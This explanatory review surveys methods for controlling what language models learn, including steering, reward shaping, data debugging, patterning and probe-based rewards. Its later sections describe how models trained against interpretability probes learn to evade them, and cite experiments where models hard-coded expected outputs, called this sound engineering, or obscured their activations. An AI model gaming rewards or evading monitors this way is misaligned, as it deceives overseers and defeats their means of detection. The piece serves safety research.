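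A large network has a vast number of directions like *v*, and training runs for many thousands of steps. As long as the loss rewards pirate speech, training will probably find one of them. Goodfire's principle is therefore "not fighting" gradient descent. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, which introduces an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, recommends shaping the loss so that learning the unwanted thing doesn't lower it.

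In the small model, the developer can do this by adding 1 to the pirate tendency throughout training. The loss is then zero from the start, so neither *u* nor *v* changes. When she removes the 1 after training, the tendency is 0. In a real network, the loss would still include errors in the maths, and training could keep reducing those.

In *preventative steering*, one of the techniques Goodfire lists as an inspiration, the developer pushes the model towards the behaviour she wants to prevent. Because the push already produces the behaviour, the model doesn't have to learn it.

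### Four ways to account for an unwanted concept

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a general account of such methods. Developers usually train a model to increase a reward *r* while staying close to its original behaviour π₀. The best possible result has the form

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If the reward is a sum of separate terms for helpfulness, accuracy, flattery and so on, each term multiplies the probability of an answer by its own factor. The developer wants to cancel the factor for flattery and leave the others alone.

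Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a flattering one, and the reward gives flattery 1 point too many. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, so the model flatters 88% of the time. If the developer subtracts a flattery score of 1 from the reward, the rate stays at 50%. If her tool detects only half of the flattery, so that she subtracts 0.5, the rate still rises to 73%.

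Bhalla and her co-authors describe four places to make the correction:

| Method | What the developer changes | How it would apply to pirate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | The network's internal activity | Add the pirate direction during training and remove it afterwards |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt | Ask for pirate speech during training and stop asking afterwards |
| Reward shaping | The reward | Subtract a score for pirate speech |
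| Data filtering | The training data | Remove or downweight the texts or words that carry pirate speech |

The derivation assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. If the best maths answers are also the most pirate-like, removing one behaviour may also weaken the other.

To test the methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted five unwanted traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the first training stage. In the second stage, which used DPO, they wrote pairs of answers for 5% of the prompts, with only the preferred answer showing the trait.

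This small share of the data was enough to produce every trait. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, by amounts that varied by trait. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits, presumably because a quality like conflict avoidance isn't tied to particular words. Planted traits are also easier to target than natural ones, since the researchers knew what to look for.

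Concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing, two of Goodfire's other inspirations, restrict what training can use. Bhalla and colleagues describe concept ablation fine-tuning as removing a concept's representation from the network. This may work if the model can fit the data without the concept. For example, blocking a few persona directions prevented emergent misalignment, because a model can learn to write insecure code without adopting a villain's personality. Seemingly similar blocking failed for pirate speech, since a model can't fit pirate texts without it.

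Gradient routing limits which weights particular data can change. A developer could send the updates from pirate words to a separate group of weights and delete that group after training. To do this, she has to know in advance which data teach the unwanted lesson.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Developers often don't know what a model will learn from a dataset. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026 to accompany the paper by Bhalla and her co-authors, describes a way to find out before training. The software runs the dataset's preferred and rejected answers through a model and tests which internal features differ between them. If a feature for praising the user is active in 30% of the preferred answers but only 10% of the rejected ones, training will probably make the model praise users more.

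Goodfire reports that its predictions matched what models learned with an R² of 0.9, meaning that they accounted for 90% of the variation. The typical error was still about a third as large as the typical spread of the changes (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). Predictions can also be accurate overall but wrong about a rare behaviour that may be important.

The main test case was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 uses to train its Olmo models. The analysis turned up several lessons that nobody had intended:

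- **Harmful requests.** Some preferred answers went along with a dangerous request because it was part of a story, while the rejected answers refused. Models trained on the data became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Changing the data or the training removed this effect and kept a similar gain in general performance.
- **Invented links.** Models began to offer many more web addresses on sensitive topics, and almost all of the addresses were made up. The interventions only partly reduced this.
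- **Praise for bad physics.** Models flattered users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although sycophancy in general hardly changed. The interventions didn't fully remove this either.
- **Fish.** One group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The preferred answers wrote the scene and the rejected ones declined, so the trained model became keen to write such stories.

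The method can find unwanted lessons that ordinary testing would miss, such as the fish, which no one would have written a test for. The links and physics examples show that finding an unwanted lesson is easier than removing it. In the planted test, the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and Goodfire found the cause and removed the effect.

Ai2 (2026) published its own account of the work, explaining how open data and intermediate versions of Olmo made it possible to trace the problems. The account retells Goodfire's results and doesn't replicate them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University developed a separate method for the same purpose. They average the internal representations of the candidate data and add that average to the activity of a model that hasn't trained on the data. The model's answers may then reveal biases that training would produce.

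### Choosing data to produce a concept

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start with the internal structure they want a model to have and calculate which training data should produce it.

Let *h* describe the mix of training data and μ a set of measurements of the network's structure. For small changes,

dμ = χ d*h*

where the matrix χ records how strongly each measurement responds to each kind of data. To get a desired change in structure, they use

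d*h* = χ† dμ

The pseudoinverse of χ, written χ†, gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. With one measurement and two kinds of text, χ might be (2, 1). To raise the measurement by 1, the developer adds 0.4 units of the first kind and 0.2 of the second, since 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.

One of their experiments resembles the lemon tree problem. A small network has to judge sequences of brackets, and two rules fit all the training data. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The sequence "())(" would distinguish the two rules because it has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested.

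The theory predicts that if two rules fit the data perfectly, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower *local learning coefficient*, λ. Roughly, λ is low if many of the weights can vary without worsening the fit. With *n* examples, the odds in favour of the rule with the lower λ are about *n* to the power of the difference in λ. If the values differ by 0.5, 10,000 examples give odds of about 100 to 1.

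Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise λ for the unwanted rule more than for the wanted one. The sequences with the largest effect were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Retraining on modified data changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

They also used the method to speed up or delay the formation of an *induction circuit* in a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit helps a model continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. These models are tiny by current standards. The theory also assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions Bayesian learning would favour, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support.

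This would be the most natural of these methods for a teacher, because it produces a list of examples to add or remove. But she needs a way to measure the structure she wants, and no one yet knows how to do that for a concept as loose as "would frost kill this?"

### A probe as the source of reward

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's internal activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a model to make fewer false claims. Checking a claim normally takes a person or a language model with web search, which is slow and expensive. But a model's activations often contain signs that a claim is false even when the model states it confidently.

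The Goodfire researchers worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, check claims in Gemma's answers, and they trained probes to predict its verdicts. The procedure then had five steps:

1. One probe finds the specific factual claims in an answer.
2. Another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
3. The software asks the model to keep, retract or correct each claim that looks false.
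4. Separate probes for retractions and corrections score the response. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text.
5. The software multiplies this score by ratings for clarity and relevance, and reinforcement learning trains the model on the result.

With all the parts running, the system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of that came from monitoring and corrections while the model was answering:

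| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections repair the claims that the probes find | 13 |

The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and placed the corrections in the text, so more than half of the headline figure doesn't depend on the training. The headline figure also relied on sampling 32 responses to each suspicious claim and using the probes to choose among them.

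Of every 100 false claims the trained model made, the probes detected about 56. The model corrected about 12 of these, retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

The lasting 10-point change in the model is modest but seems real. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the change didn't come from saying less. Most scores on standard tests hardly moved, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini also graded the final answers, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked the grading by hand to guard against this.

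The probes cost about a hundredth as much as using Gemini as the judge. The researchers estimate that 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, gives a lower figure for the probes, about $2,500 for a run of 360 steps.

### The case against training on interpretability tools

Many AI safety researchers object to this approach. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques." He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need interpretability techniques to detect when the model misbehaves. Byrnes (2026) quotes both statements in *In (highly contingent!)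 defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with them about straightforward training of language models.

Suppose a model deceives its user in 10% of its attempts, and a probe catches nine in ten of those. If a penalty removes the deception the probe catches, 90 honest attempts remain for every deceptive one. If undetected deception earns slightly more reward than honesty, and each update multiplies its odds relative to honesty by 1.1, it will be more common than honesty after 48 updates. The developers will no longer have an honest model, and they will have lost their means of noticing because the probe won't detect the remaining deception.

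Goodfire accepts that naive versions of the technique fail in this way. Its main safeguard in the hallucination work was to run the probe on the frozen copy. If training could adjust the activations that the probe reads, the model could keep its false claims and change only how it represents them. The frozen copy doesn't change, so the model can raise its score only by writing different text. According to Goodfire, this safeguard kept working over billions of tokens of training. Prasad and colleagues also found that the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, though they add that further training might change this.

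The frozen copy blocks one way for the model to inflate its score, but the model can still learn to write text that the probe overrates. This is because the copy and its probe together turn a text into a score, as a reward model does.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* discusses both routes, drawing mainly on *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and others. In standard reinforcement learning, a probe affects only the advantage, the weight that training gives to an answer. The gradient never passes through the probe, so training doesn't directly reward the model for writing the same text with different activations. But it does favour any text that the probe misses. In the experiments, some models solved programming tasks by copying the expected result into their code and described this as a sound engineering decision. Others admitted the trick after the part of the answer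 that counted, or filled the text with noise.

Taufeeque and others prevented this by penalising detected deception more heavily and keeping the model closer to its original behaviour. When both the penalty and the constraint were strong enough, all four of their models became honest and still solved as many tasks as models with no incentive to cheat.

The review suggests that whether a probe keeps working depends largely on whether the model can easily find an honest way to earn the reward. The hallucination probes may have survived because the model could earn it by stating what it knew and admitting what it didn't. In an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, the model was rewarded for the behaviour the probe was supposed to detect, and it learned to evade the probe, partly by changing its activations rather than its text. This fits Goodfire's rule about not fighting gradient descent. It is also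 discouraging, because deception is most worrying when honesty isn't rewarded.

### Byrnes's conditional defence

Byrnes thinks a different design could avoid the most obvious failure. He compares this design to compassion. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so he infers that something in the brain detects beliefs and turns them into rewards. Yet people don't usually lose their compassion by learning to hide such beliefs from themselves.

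He attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires separately and updating them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change according to how well they predict events, so the reward doesn't directly push beliefs into a form the reward system can't read. A language model doesn't have this division, because the same training changes everything in it.

Byrnes weakened the claim a few days later. If the system happens upon a plan to deceive without triggering the alarm, it will earn a reward and repeat the plan. His design wouldn't directly create such a plan, but it wouldn't prevent one. He considers the design a direction worth studying but doesn't claim it would make an advanced AI safe.

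### Independent tests

Goodfire's own researchers produced the main results on hallucination and data debugging, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells Silico, which includes predictive data debugging. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico as the first platform for intentional model design. But Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, accepts that some training techniques are risky enough to avoid, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

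Results from other groups are mixed. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe identified the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe's output to the reward. This shows that an accurate probe can still work very badly as a reward. The study was a Stanford student project with a very small model, though they repeated it with one three times the size.

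*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similar failure in robotics. Some internal features of a robot's control model seemed to be associated with success. The researchers could easily select actions that scored much higher on those features, but the robot didn't succeed more often, because the features didn't cause success. The researchers didn't train the model, so it had no chance to learn evasion.

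*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* cites an experiment with a better result, in which a model solving programming problems had access to the function that graded it. In every run, a penalty based on a probe stopped the model from cheating, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate. A minority of runs showed signs that the model was evading the probe.

### Keeping a separate tool for testing

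Even if a probe still works after training, developers need an independent check. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to be fast because they run on every example. Developers test a model thoroughly only once before release, so they can use much slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a network.

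This works only if the two sets of tools have different blind spots. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that evaded one might evade the others too. The review similarly concludes, crediting Daniel Kokotajlo, that developers may train on some measure of good behaviour, internal or not, as long as they keep other measures that don't resemble it. The review admits that it is hard to tell how closely two measures are related.

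A tool can also stop working when nobody has trained against it. Taufeeque and others trained a model in a setting that rewarded cheating, with no probe in the reward. Before training, general-purpose deception probes had an AUC of about 0.99, meaning they almost always scored a deceptive answer higher than an honest one. Afterwards their AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe trained on examples of the cheating detected it perfectly, so the information was still in the network, but the old probes were reading the wrong direction. A developer who sets a probe aside for testing therefore has to check it on fresh, labelled examples after every round of training, and someone still has to recognise the bad behaviour to label them.
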